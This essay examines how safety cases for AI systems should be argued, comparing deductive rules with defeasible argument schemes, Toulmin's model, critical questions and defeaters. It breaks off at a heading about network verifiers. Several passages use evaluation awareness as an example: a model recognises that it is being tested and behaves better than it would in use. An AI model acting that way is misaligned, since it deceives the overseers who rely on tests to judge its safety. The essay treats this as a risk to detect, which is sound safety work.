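# Deductive Rules and Defeasible Argument Schemes in Safety Cases for AI Systems

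## Safety cases and the two kinds of inference

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This definition follows a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms. Researchers have adapted the method to AI, at first mainly for systems built for one narrow purpose and, since 2024, for the most capable general-purpose models.

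*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British nuclear site. The UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, and other industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The change was partly regulatory. Instead of prescribing measures and checking compliance, the regulator sets a goal under the newer approach, and the operator chooses the means and has to argue that they are enough.

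Safety cases have a mixed record. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links that failure to confirmation bias, in which authors who presume that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees with them. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

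AI companies have still taken up safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) records that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides an assurance case into a claim that states the property at issue, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. Assurance cases include safety cases but also cover other properties, such as security. The argument is usually a hierarchy in which a broad claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest directly on evidence.

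*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has this shape. It addresses the risk that an AI system will help people carry out cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Tests can settle the claims near the bottom, such as the claim that the system scored no higher than an "apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks that involve finding software vulnerabilities. The move from test scores to that lowest claim is an evidential step, and every move from lower claims to a higher one is a reasoning step.

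Two notations are commonly used to draw such hierarchies. Researchers at the University of York originated the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains it. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a rectangle called a goal, and a reference to evidence is a circle called a solution. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes how lower goals support a higher one. Arrows run downward from each goal to its support. The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes one type of node for each word in the name and makes the argument node optional where the link is obvious. Rushby finds the two notations similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. He sees a larger difference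 in emphasis, with CAE authors putting more into the written justification of each step and GSN authors relying more on the diagram to present the argument.

Neither notation ensures that an argument is good, and the GSN standard states explicitly that drawing an argument does not establish its truth. An arrow between two goals records the author's assertion that the lower goal supports the higher one, and it looks the same whether the support is a proof or a reasonable guess.

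### Valid and defeasible inference

An inference is deductively valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a stock example:

- Anne is Jack's sister.
- Every sister Jack has is red-haired.
- Therefore Anne has red hair.

No situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false. That is all validity amounts to, and it is a fact about the link between the statements. If one of Jack's sisters is in fact blonde, the argument remains valid, but it is not sound. A sound argument is deductively valid and has true premises. (Safety engineers sometimes use "sound" more loosely. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply it to a case whose deductive steps are valid and whose other steps pass a chosen threshold of credibility.)

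An inference is defeasible when it gives good reason to accept a conclusion that further information could still overturn. For example, Harry was born in Bermuda when it was a British colony, and people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, so Harry is presumably a British subject. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Rushby calls such inferences inductive, as engineers usually do, and Hawkins judges that safety arguments consist mostly of them.

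The two kinds of inference differ in how an added premise can affect them. If a conclusion C follows validly from premises P and Q, it also follows from P, Q and any further statement R, because every situation in which P, Q and R are all true is one in which P and Q are true, and C is true in all of those. Logicians call this property monotonicity. For example, "Anne has red hair" follows from "Anne is one of Jack's sisters" and "All of Jack's sisters have red hair". It still follows from them if we learn that Anne dyed her hair black this morning, but the second premise is now false.

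In Harry's case, by contrast, the premises no longer support the conclusion once we add that both his parents were foreign nationals, even though he was still born in Bermuda and people born there are still generally British subjects. If we also add that Harry has since taken British nationality, the conclusion is supported again, but on new grounds. Verheij recounts that, from the 1980s, AI researchers built formal systems, known as nonmonotonic logics, in which a reasoner can withdraw conclusions in this way.

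Prakken (2009), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, combines strict and defeasible rules in one system. A strict rule (P → C) means that if P holds, C holds without exception. A defeasible rule (P ⇒ C) means that if P holds, C presumably holds. Prakken treats the type of rule separately from whether the premises are open to challenge. If a deductive argument, which uses only strict rules, starts from a premise that is open to challenge, its conclusion is open to challenge too.

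### Toulmin's model

The Harry example comes from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), in which the philosopher Stephen Toulmin attacked the assumption that every significant argument can take the form of a geometric proof. He replaced premises and conclusion with six elements. His work shaped the early development of GSN, and Hawkins regards it as the foundation of all the safety notations.

Suppose a developer sends a language model 3,000 requests for help with serious crimes. The model refuses all of them, and the developer writes, "The model refused in 3,000 tests, so it will refuse in use."

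| Element | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | The facts from which the argument starts | The model refused all 3,000 criminal requests in the test |
| Claim | The conclusion | The model will refuse such requests in use |
| Warrant | The general rule that licenses the step | A model that refuses throughout a broad test will generally refuse in use |
| Backing | The reason for trusting the warrant | With earlier models, test results matched later records of use |
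| Qualifier | The strength of the step | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the warrant would not apply | Users find wordings that the test lacked, or the model recognised the test |

The last entry refers to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

The developer's sentence gives the grounds and the claim but omits the warrant, on which the argument depends. Toulmin observed that warrants which sound alike can have very different backing. "A whale will be a mammal" rests on a system of classification, "a Bermudan will be a Briton" on statute, and "a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim" on statistics. The developer's warrant is like the last. Its backing has to be a record of how behaviour in use has compared with behaviour in tests, because no law or definition makes the two match. A new model may depart from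 that record.

Toulmin also distinguished grounds from facts that only rule out a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not foreigners creates no such presumption, but it removes one way the presumption could fail. Evidence that the model cannot tell tests from real use plays the same role. By itself it gives no reason to expect the model to refuse, but it removes one way the inference from the 3,000 recorded refusals could fail. A reader who counted it as more successful tests would misunderstand its role.

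A deductive argument similar to the example would be that the model refused all 3,000 test requests, request 1,742 was one of them, and so the model refused request 1,742. This argument is valid, but it does not help anyone decide whether to release the model, because the premises already contain the conclusion. Toulmin called such arguments analytic and doubted that any practical argument is analytic, since people argue to get from what they are confident about to what they are not. Rushby considers Toulmin's influence on safety cases unfortunate because a reader can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter in classical logic but not in Toulmin's model.

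### Schemes and critical questions

Toulmin offered one layout for all arguments, whereas the philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued the common patterns of everyday reasoning. An argumentation scheme is a template for a common kind of defeasible argument, with questions for testing it. One of the simplest is the argument from position to know: a person is in a position to know whether something is true and says that it is, so it is plausibly true. In Walton's example, a passer-by who seems to know the streets says that City Hall is in a certain direction, and the listener goes that way.

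Each scheme has a standard set of questions, called critical questions. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) gives three for this scheme: whether the source is in a position to know, whether they are honest and reliable, and whether they really made the assertion. Asking one shifts the burden back to the arguer, and an unsatisfactory answer weakens or defeats the argument. In the paper's translation into formal logic, a scheme becomes a defeasible rule, and a critical question becomes a pointer to a possible counter-argument, which may follow its own scheme. For instance, someone may doubt the passer-by's honesty because of what another passer-by said.

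The developer's sentence also fits a scheme, the argument from a sample: every observed case had a property, so other cases of the kind will have it. Its critical questions include how many cases the sample held, how the tester chose them, and whether the remaining cases differ from them in some way that matters. Asking these questions takes no special knowledge of language models, and each concerns something the sentence leaves out. Safety engineers already work in a similar way. GSN has a stock of patterns, which are reusable outlines for whole arguments, and Rushby notes that the guidance on using them takes the form of critical questions. A list of questions covers the familiar ways a kind of argument goes wrong. Good answers to all of them strengthen the conclusion but leave it defeasible, because the argument may still fail in a way nobody has listed.

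### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. Prakken takes from the philosopher John Pollock the distinction between rebutting defeaters, which attack an argument's conclusion, and undercutting defeaters, which attack its inference. Prakken adds undermining defeaters, which attack its premises. All three can apply to the refusal example.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose a safety case concludes from test results that a model will refuse requests for ransomware once it is released. If a user persuades the model to write working ransomware a week after release, that conclusion is false, however well the tests went.

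An undermining defeater attacks a premise. For example, an engineer might reread the test logs and find that the premise that the model refused 3,000 times is false, because the scoring program counted every reply that began with an apology as a refusal, including dozens in which the model apologised and then helped.

Undercutting defeaters weaken the inference from the premises to the conclusion without disputing either. Suppose researchers find that the model recognises the test format and is more cautious when it does. The 3,000 refusals still happened, and the model may well refuse in use, but the refusals are now much weaker evidence that it will.

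Each challenge needs a different repair. After the ransomware incident, the developer has to change the model, add safeguards or narrow the claim. The scoring error requires a recount, and evaluation awareness requires a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. In the GSN standard, a dashed arrow points at the goal, evidence or supporting link being challenged, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. The standard also warns reviewers against the common mistake of challenging valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it. A reviewer would make this mistake by concluding from evaluation awareness that the test results are false.

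Whether a doubt applies to a premise or to a reasoning step depends partly on how the author has written the argument. If the developer adds the premise "the model behaves in use as it does in tests", evaluation awareness undermines that premise instead of undercutting a step. In Barrett and colleagues' worked example, a successful test of an emergency shutdown procedure supports a claim about how fast staff can take an AI system offline, and an explicit side-claim states that the test was representative of real conditions. Someone who doubts that staff would follow the procedure under pressure can then challenge the side-claim. Deductivism is the view that every reasoning step should be deductively valid and all doubt should lie in the premises, so deductivists write out such statements as a general policy.

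The use of "undercutting" varies a little. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), apply it to evidence that is too weak for the confidence its claim requires. They also compare defeaters to hazards, since reviewers have to search for ways a safety case could fail just as engineers have to search for ways a system could do harm.

### Systems that learn their behaviour from data

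For conventional safety-critical software, Rushby describes a process that goes from requirements to specifications to executable code, with evidence that each level agrees with the one above. One of his examples comes from DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. To show that the software's high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements, a reviewer checks that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and that nothing appears there without a reason. Both documents are written and finite, so the reviewer can check every item against the text. Once each item is established, the step to "all the items are correct" is deductive. Reviewers can still make mistakes about single items, and the requirements themselves may be wrong.

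A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Its developers write the training program, choose the data and perhaps publish a description of how the model ought to behave. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, which nobody derives from that description. The description states a goal, and a reviewer cannot use it as a specification from which to work down to the code. To learn what the model does, people mostly have to try it, and they can do so on only a sample of the requests it will meet. Rushby points out that all assurance has to address a potentially infinite range of circumstances with finite resources. With a learned system, reviewers have much less to support the inference from the sample to a claim about the model's behaviour in general.

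Feakins and colleagues object that current AI safety cases rely too heavily on this kind of evidence. They argue that these cases present a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want evidence from the whole life of an AI system, including how its developers changed training to limit dangerous capabilities. This would give a case broader grounds but would not by itself make its steps deductive, because what developers know about how a training method affects behaviour also comes largely from testing the resulting models.

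The cyberattack template shows where the choice between the two kinds of inference arises. At some point the author has to get from its lowest claims, about scores on tasks already run, to its top claim, about attacks nobody has yet seen. This takes either a defeasible step or a valid one with an added premise that the tasks are a fair guide to the attacks.

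## Whether every reasoning step should be deductive

Rushby thinks every reasoning step in a safety case should be deductively valid. He accepts that the case as a whole can only be defeasible, because nobody can know everything that might affect a system's safety, but he thinks only the evidential steps have to be defeasible. He supports this deductivist position mainly with an argument about missing premises.

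### The missing-premise argument

In a defeasible reasoning step, some subclaims p₁ to pₙ suggest a broader claim c:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *suggest* c

Rushby assumes that any reasonable step of this kind is almost valid, and that some further premise a would close the gap:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ *imply* c

If nobody can imagine such a premise, Rushby regards the original step as a fallacy. Otherwise, all the doubt about the step is doubt about a. An author who knows anything about a ought to state it, and one who knows nothing about a cannot say how large the gap is. He concludes that nobody can estimate the doubt in a defeasible reasoning step.

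Suppose a developer argues that an AI agent cannot leak customer records because it has no internet access and cannot send email. The missing premise is that the internet and email are the only ways for records to get out. Once the developer writes this down, a reviewer can examine it, and may remember that an outside contractor reads the agent's log files. The developer could instead keep the original premises and weaken the conclusion to "either the agent cannot leak records, or there is a route we have not listed". The two repairs are logically equivalent, and the weaker conclusion is all that the original premises established.

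Safety engineers often try to strengthen a defeasible step with confidence claims, which are extra statements that give a reason to trust the step, for example that the requirements were easy to check. Rushby thinks some confidence claims are missing premises that belong in the argument, and he suspects the rest do nothing. He also knows of no method for deciding when a case has enough of them, so authors keep adding more as a precaution.

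To check a deductive step, a reviewer only has to decide whether the conclusion must be true if the subclaims are. The reviewer can check each step without keeping the whole case in mind. Software can help, since automated theorem provers routinely handle problems with millions of terms. Such a program would reject "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is dead". People would still have to judge whether the premises are true.

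Rushby exempts evidential steps from the deductive requirement. Engineers can measure a length directly, but they have to infer a property like correctness from several indirect observations, each of which adds some support. Once the combined support passes a threshold, they treat the claim as settled and reason from it. Other researchers have proposed weighing the whole case in this way. Rushby objects that the intermediate claims would then serve no purpose, and the case would become a collection of evidence for a single conclusion.

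One objection is that valid steps are hard to write. Rushby replies that the difficulty may be real, in which case defeasible steps only make the task look easier. Authors can choose their intermediate claims, much as mathematicians choose lemmas. He says that if the only subclaims strong enough to imply the conclusion have poor evidence, the engineers should change the system's design.

A more philosophical objection comes from Carl Hempel's work on scientific laws. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but this rule has endless exceptions, such as when something rigid encases the bar or somebody is hammering one end flat. No author can list every exception to a reasoning step either, so perhaps all such steps are defeasible. Rushby more or less grants this and admits that his own position is, philosophically, hubris. But he sees no practical gain in calling the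 steps defeasible, since nobody can measure the unknown exceptions. He also expects reviewers to push harder against an author who says "these are the only exceptions that matter" than against one who says "there may be others", which an experiment could test.

### Resolving conflicts before drawing the conclusion

Defeasible logics can calculate which conclusions still hold when premises conflict. Rushby imagines a reviewer who rejects "all men are mortal" because he owns a CD called *The Immortal James Brown*. In classical logic, the premises now contradict each other, so any conclusion follows. A defeasible logic can prefer the more specific premise and conclude that James Brown is immortal and Socrates is mortal. If someone then points out that James Brown is dead, the general rule applies to him again.

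Rushby thinks defeasible logic is useful for a robot whose cameras disagree, or for an emergency doctor who has to treat a patient before all the results are in. But he thinks people writing or reviewing a safety case who find a contradiction should work out which premise is wrong, record why, and then draw the conclusion by classical logic. They may use defeasible logic to explore what a proposed defeater would affect, but not to reach the verdict.

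This is convincing where an answer is available, as it is for the CD. It is harder to apply where nobody can settle the question before the planned release, as may happen with evaluation awareness. Under Rushby's rule, the developer must then either find enough evidence to treat the disputed premise as settled or do without the conclusion. A defeasible logic would offer a provisional conclusion, which a developer in a hurry might well prefer.

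### Natural language deductivism as a method

*Assurance 2.0* applies Rushby's position by adopting natural language deductivism, which treats an argument in ordinary language as an approximation to a valid proof. Because the premises are plausible, not certain, the conclusion is only plausible too. Reasoning steps should be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and an author who cannot make a step valid must acknowledge the gap.

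Authors build their arguments from five kinds of block:

- Evidence incorporation takes a fact from a piece of evidence.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim with another that supports it.
- Calculation derives one value from others.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise.

Each block is valid only under certain conditions, which the author states as side claims. For example, *Assurance 2.0* argues that a testing process is sound because the testers followed a sound procedure, had a sound way of judging each result, and tested the software that will actually run. This argument is valid only with the side claim that nothing else could make the process unsound. That side claim needs its own evidence, just as engineers need evidence that their list of hazards is complete.

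Early in a project the author may not know what the side claim should be. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software tools insert a dummy side claim, "something missing here", which makes the step formally valid but has no evidence behind it. Work can then continue, and the unsupported claim remains as a reminder of the gap.

The method is also stricter about evidence. It is not enough that a test result is likely if the claim is true. The result should also be unlikely if the claim is false. One measure that *Assurance 2.0* discusses, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e given the claim c with its probability given that c is false:

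[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose a model that will refuse criminal requests in use has a 99% chance of passing a refusal test, and one that will not has only a 10% chance. The measure is then 0.89/1.09, or about 0.82. But if models that will not refuse in use usually recognise the test and behave well in it, their chance of passing might be 90%. The measure then falls to 0.09/1.89, or about 0.05, so a pass is very weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend making this comparison in words such as "low" and "high", because asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false matters more than the exact figures.

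They also work through a case based on random testing, as used for some nuclear systems. In their first draft, the test report directly supports a claim about how rarely the system will fail. They then separate what the report establishes, that the system passed N tests, from what it implies about reliability. To the second step they add a side claim that the statistical model is valid and that the analyst has applied it correctly. Next they observe that an unreliable system could also pass N tests if the testers ignored failures along the way, so they change the claim to N successes in a row and no failures at any other time.

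Under *Assurance 2.0*, a case is finished when its authors have dealt with every doubt they have found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They may leave small doubts unresolved if they have examined and consciously accepted them.

### Converting a step from tests to use

The same treatment works on the example of the developer whose model refused 3,000 requests for help with serious crimes. The original argument has one premise:

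- The model refused all 3,000 criminal requests in the test.
- Therefore it will refuse such requests in use.

The natural missing premise is "the tests represent use". In the ordinary sense, this means that the 3,000 requests are a fair sample of what users will ask. That does not make the argument valid. A model that helps with one criminal request in every 10,000 has about a 74% chance of refusing all 3,000 requests in a fair sample, so both premises could easily be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument needs something stronger:

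- The model refused all 3,000 criminal requests in the test.
- If the model refuses every request in this test, it will refuse all such requests in use.
- Therefore it will refuse such requests in use.

The inference can no longer be disputed, but all the doubt about it now applies to the second premise, so the developer has no more reason to trust the model than before.

So far this is only a change of wording. The gain comes when the developer breaks the second premise into claims that different kinds of evidence can support:

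1. Every criminal request that users make is of the same kind as some request in the test.
2. The model and safeguards in the test are the ones that users will get.
3. The model behaves the same way in tests and in use.
4. If the model refuses the test requests of a given kind, it would refuse every request of that kind.

Together these claims imply the second premise. Logs from earlier models bear on claim 1, good records can settle claim 2, and experiments on evaluation awareness bear on claim 3. Claim 4 is the hardest to defend, because a single wording that gets past the model makes it false. Nothing in the original sentence showed that it depended on such a strong claim. A developer who sees this will probably retreat to claiming that the model refuses nearly all such requests, and will then have to say how many failures are acceptable.

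An author can avoid this work by connecting evidence directly to a broad claim. Feakins and colleagues find an example in the cyberattack template, which claims that the AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The diagram connects this claim directly to evidence, with no argument in between. They object that a safety case exists to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The CAE notation lets authors omit the argument where the link is obvious, but "no risk" is a very strong claim and hardly follows obviously from any set of test results.

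The example also shows a loophole in deductivism. Since evidential steps may be defeasible, an author can follow the rule by making a large inference in an evidential step and keeping the few reasoning steps above it valid. The nuclear example in *Assurance 2.0* suggests closing this loophole by letting an evidential step establish only what the testers observed. Any further conclusion then has to be drawn in a reasoning step, which needs a side claim.

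### Objections to the added premise

Claim 4 illustrates a standard complaint about deductivism. The original argument gave a fair reason to expect refusals. The converted argument is valid, but one of its premises is almost certainly false, so it is unsound and establishes nothing. Walton made the same point about expert opinion. People sensibly rely on experts, but making that inference deductive requires the premise that whatever an expert says is true, which is plainly false.

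Weakening the premise to say that models which pass such a test *usually* refuse in use does not help much. The weaker premise may well be true, but it validly implies only that this model belongs to a group whose members usually refuse. The further inference that this model will refuse is still defeasible.

Wehr (2015), in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, quotes Walton's remark and calls it close to a straw man. A deductive argument needs only a premise about the particular expert and statement, not a rule that covers all experts. He imagines a trial in which a forensic expert testifies that a car was travelling at least 75 miles per hour before it skidded. The prosecutor can begin with the premise "if the expert said this, it is true". If anyone objects, she can replace it with premises about the length of the skid marks, the weight of the car and the physics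 of friction, which are easier to accept than the expert's word.

The prosecutor's argument improves because physics supports the expert's opinion. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of how training leads a language model to refuse requests. The developer can replace "the tests represent use" with the four narrower claims, but some of those still rest on observed samples. Wehr's reply shows that the added premise need not be an absurd generalisation, but not that a better premise is always available.

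Critics can also doubt whether the added premise is any easier to judge than the step it replaces. An author can make any step deductive, however weak, by adding the premise "if the subclaims are true, then so is the conclusion". A reviewer who cannot decide whether the test results support the conclusion cannot decide whether that conditional is true either. Conversion helps only when the author finds a premise with more content than this conditional.

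People can often estimate from a track record how much a missing premise matters, even if they don't know what it is. This is a gap in the missing-premise argument, which relies on such estimates being impossible. Suppose that refusals in tests matched refusals in use for 18 of 20 earlier models, and that nobody knows what went wrong with the other two. A developer could reasonably put the reliability of the step at around 90% for a similar model. A deductivist can fairly answer that this record is evidence and belongs in an evidential step beneath the added premise. But a deductivist who gives this answer can no longer claim that the doubt was impossible to measure, and is only recommending where to record it.

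Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, use the theory of knowledge to argue that a good safety case can give people knowledge, and not just a belief, that a system is safe, provided that a reliable process produced the belief. This knowledge is fallible, meaning that it could still turn out to be false. They think infallible knowledge is out of reach for AI systems in particular, partly because developers cannot be sure how a trained system will behave, and partly because buyers can use it in ways its developers never considered.

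Their main example is a system that predicts when a hospital patient is ready to come off a ventilator. It might be acceptably safe in a hospital where the staff have had training in its use, and unsafe in one where they haven't. None of this counts against deductivism itself. Rushby also thinks the top claim of a safety case is uncertain, and he would write "the staff have had training" as a premise that is true in the first hospital and false in the second.

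Kaas and Habli also raise the practical objection that formal arguments are hard for most people to follow, while safety cases have to persuade doctors and patients as well as engineers. This has some force against Wehr, who wants arguments in symbolic logic, but less against natural language deductivism, whose arguments are in ordinary sentences.

### Naming the inference and asking its questions

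Converting a defeasible step into a deductive one also removes information about the kind of inference it was. Once an author has added the right conditional, a generalisation from a sample, an analogy with an earlier model and an appeal to an expert all have the same form: if A then B; A; therefore B. These inferences fail in different ways, but a reviewer can no longer tell from the form which failures to look for. The rival approach is to leave each inference defeasible and name its type, so that reviewers can ask the critical questions for that type.

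*Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) sets out ten schemes for this purpose, drawn from the engineering literature, with 25 critical questions in total. The table lists one question for each scheme.

| Scheme | Premise | Conclusion | One critical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | Engineers have dealt with all identified hazards | The system is acceptably safe | How complete is the list of hazards? |
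| Functional decomposition | Each safety-related function is safe, and no functions interact dangerously | The system is acceptably safe | Is the list of functions complete? |
| Fault tree analysis | A diagram of a hazard's causes gives it probability p | The hazard has probability p | Are the root causes independent? |
| Historical data | An event has been rare | It will be rare | Has the system changed since? |
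| Formal verification | A mathematical analysis shows that the system meets its safety specification | The system meets it | Did the analysts do the proof correctly? |
| Verification testing | Tests show that the system meets its safety specification | The system meets it | How rigorous were the tests? |
| Validation testing | Tests under operating conditions show that the system is safe | The system is safe | How well do the tests reflect real use? |
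| Diverse evidence | Several items of evidence each support a claim | The claim is true | Are the items independent? |
| Redundancy | The system has replicas of a component | The component is reliable | Do the replicas have different designs? |
| Development process | The team used a standard process for an activity | The team did it properly | Does the process suit the situation? |

Yuan and Kelly illustrate the scheme for historical data with the Nimrod accident, in which all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft's safety case rated a fuel leak "improbable" on the basis of past incidents. One critical question is whether the source is credible, and the official review noted that the incident database might not capture minor leaks. Another is whether other sources agree, and maintenance staff thought leaks were far more common than the data suggested. A third is whether the system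 has changed, and engineers had modified the Nimrod to refuel in flight. Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking such questions might have prevented the accident, but they make that judgement with hindsight and did not test whether having the list helps engineers find more faults.

The critical question "Do the tests reflect real use?" corresponds to the premise that they do, and "How complete is the list of hazards?" corresponds to the side claim that the list is complete. Most critical questions can be converted into side claims in this way, so the two methods can work together. Deductive form shows that a premise is missing, and a list of questions suggests what it might be. A deductivist reviewing the Nimrod case could have added the premise "future leaks will be as rare as past ones" without examining it further. The critical question about modifications would have directed the reviewer's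 attention to the refuelling system.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply the idea of labelling to AI. They reviewed 112 studies and propose that a mature safety case should declare which kind of reasoning supports each claim, and under what conditions that reasoning is acceptable. They distinguish five kinds:

- *Deductive* reasoning works from fixed rules and designs. If a system has no external network access, for instance, it cannot send data out over the network. It needs stable premises and is seldom enough for behaviour that emerges from training.
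- *Inductive* reasoning generalises from test results or trials, and is only as good as the coverage of the tests.
- *Statistical* reasoning estimates quantities such as the rate of harm. It is sensitive to the choice of measure and to assumptions such as independence.
- *Abductive* reasoning looks for the best explanation of something odd. When a program keeps crashing, engineers might suspect a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating, and settle on the memory leak after a repair to the memory module stops the crashes. It depends on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias.
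- *Analogical* reasoning transfers a conclusion from a similar system, and weakens as the systems differ.

The labels are useful only if authors apply them correctly, and some of Lee and colleagues' examples are doubtful. They label as deductive an argument that a document-evaluation system is safe because it meets the acceptance criteria for its policies, testing, controls and monitoring. One criterion is a success rate above 95% on tests of fairness and robustness, and the conclusion follows only with the further premise that any system that meets the criteria is safe. They also label as deductive the argument that a model's built-in tendency to refuse prevents unsafe actions, although elsewhere they say that such arguments also need tests of the model's behaviour. A reviewer who trusted the label would not think to ask whether the cases tested were an adequate sample.

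In another of their examples, a developer argues that its system follows the company's safety framework, that no system which follows the framework poses unacceptable risks, and that the system therefore poses none. Lee and colleagues classify this argument as deductive, and it is valid. But its strength depends on the second premise, and the only support for that premise would be experience with earlier systems or someone's confidence in the framework. Deductivists will say that the deductive form makes the doubtful premise easy to see, while critics will say that "deductive" is a misleading name for an argument that depends on a track record.

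The two approaches also differ over who has to act first. In Walton's account, a defeasible argument stands until someone asks a critical question that the arguer cannot answer. Under *Assurance 2.0*, an unsupported side claim leaves the case incomplete even if nobody has challenged it.

Wehr uses this difference to argue against defeasible argument. Suppose an author offers several separate reasons for a conclusion. If a critic refutes one, the author can say that the argument is a little weaker but still holds, and the critic has to start on the next. Wehr thinks this "puts too great a burden on the critic". In a deductive argument, the author has to state how the reasons combine. For example, a prosecutor might claim that a suspect is guilty if the murder weapon was his, a witness saw him flee and his blood was at the scene. The defence then needs to refute only the weakest of the three.

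The criticism applies to many AI safety arguments, in which a developer lists test results, outside reviews, monitoring and a record of earlier releases without saying how much each contributes. Outsiders often have less time and information than the developer, so a rule that makes them refute everything favours the developer. But Wehr's remedy is too strict if it makes every reason essential. Engineers include independent safeguards so that the system stays safe when one of them fails. A valid argument can include the premise that either safeguard is sufficient by itself, as long as the author is willing to defend it. Rushby allows several items of evidence to add up in support of one claim. Wehr also limits his proposal to contentious public questions for which people have plenty of time, and accepts that quicker and looser reasoning is better when they do not.

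### What reviewers find

Much of this dispute is about whether reviewers catch more errors when an author writes deductively valid steps or when the reviewers have a list of questions to ask. The evidence on this is limited.

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases and judged that fallacies occurred in them with significant frequency. Rushby reports that all three contained fallacious reasoning and that, on a close reading of the study, different reviewers found different errors. Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are, but they show that published safety cases can contain them. The disagreement between reviewers suggests that one careful reader is not a reliable check.

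Rushby uses this result to support deductivism, arguing that deductive form makes such fallacies less likely and easier to detect. The study cannot confirm this, because none of the three cases had a deductive structure to compare with the others. A defender of critical questions could cite the same fallacies just as well, and argue that the reviewers would have agreed more if they had all worked through the same list.

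Adelman, Lehner and colleagues tested, among other things, whether drawing up a Toulmin structure affects how people reassess an argument, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* (2007). According to Rushby, the participants judged the soundness of arguments in two invented magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers advised caution about the benefits claimed for tools for structuring arguments. Rushby agrees with the caution but considers the experiment a poor match for safety cases. An inconclusive result on magazine articles gives little reason to expect that engineers would do better or worse with Toulmin diagrams of their own systems.

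In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren presented formal arguments in plain English and compared people's judgements with the results of the formal theory. The two matched in most cases, which gives some support to the idea that formal theories of argumentation resemble the way people reason. The match does not show that people who use these theories make fewer mistakes, since a theory could match human judgement and share its errors.

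Readers also find it hard to judge whether a step is deductively valid. Rushby cites a well-known puzzle: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The argument is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips, but many university students call it valid. Reviewers may therefore approve a step that its author has wrongly presented as deductive. A theorem prover would catch the error, but somebody would first have to translate the safety case into a formal language, and could make mistakes in doing so.

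In favor of deductive steps, Wehr reports that writing deductive arguments exposed omissions in his own thinking on subjects he had considered for years. For example, when he argued for ending Canada's ban on blood donations from men who have had sex with men, he found that he could not reach his conclusion without assuming that few additional donors would lie about their risks. This is one author's account of writing his own arguments, not of reviewing other people's.

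None of these studies gave reviewers the same safety case in both forms. To test the difference directly, researchers could plant known errors in a case, write one version with valid steps and side claims and another with labelled schemes and critical questions, and randomly assign reviewers to the versions. They would need to count faulty premises separately from faulty inferences. Deductivists expect the deductive version to leave few faulty inferences to find. Because that version is supposed to move all the doubt into the premises, it would be more informative to compare whether its reviewers also find more of the false premises.

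## What can be proved about a trained network

A trained network is a definite mathematical object. Anyone with the file of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can calculate its output for any input. A statement about those outputs is therefore mathematical and may be provable.

Networks consist of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

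### How a verifier works

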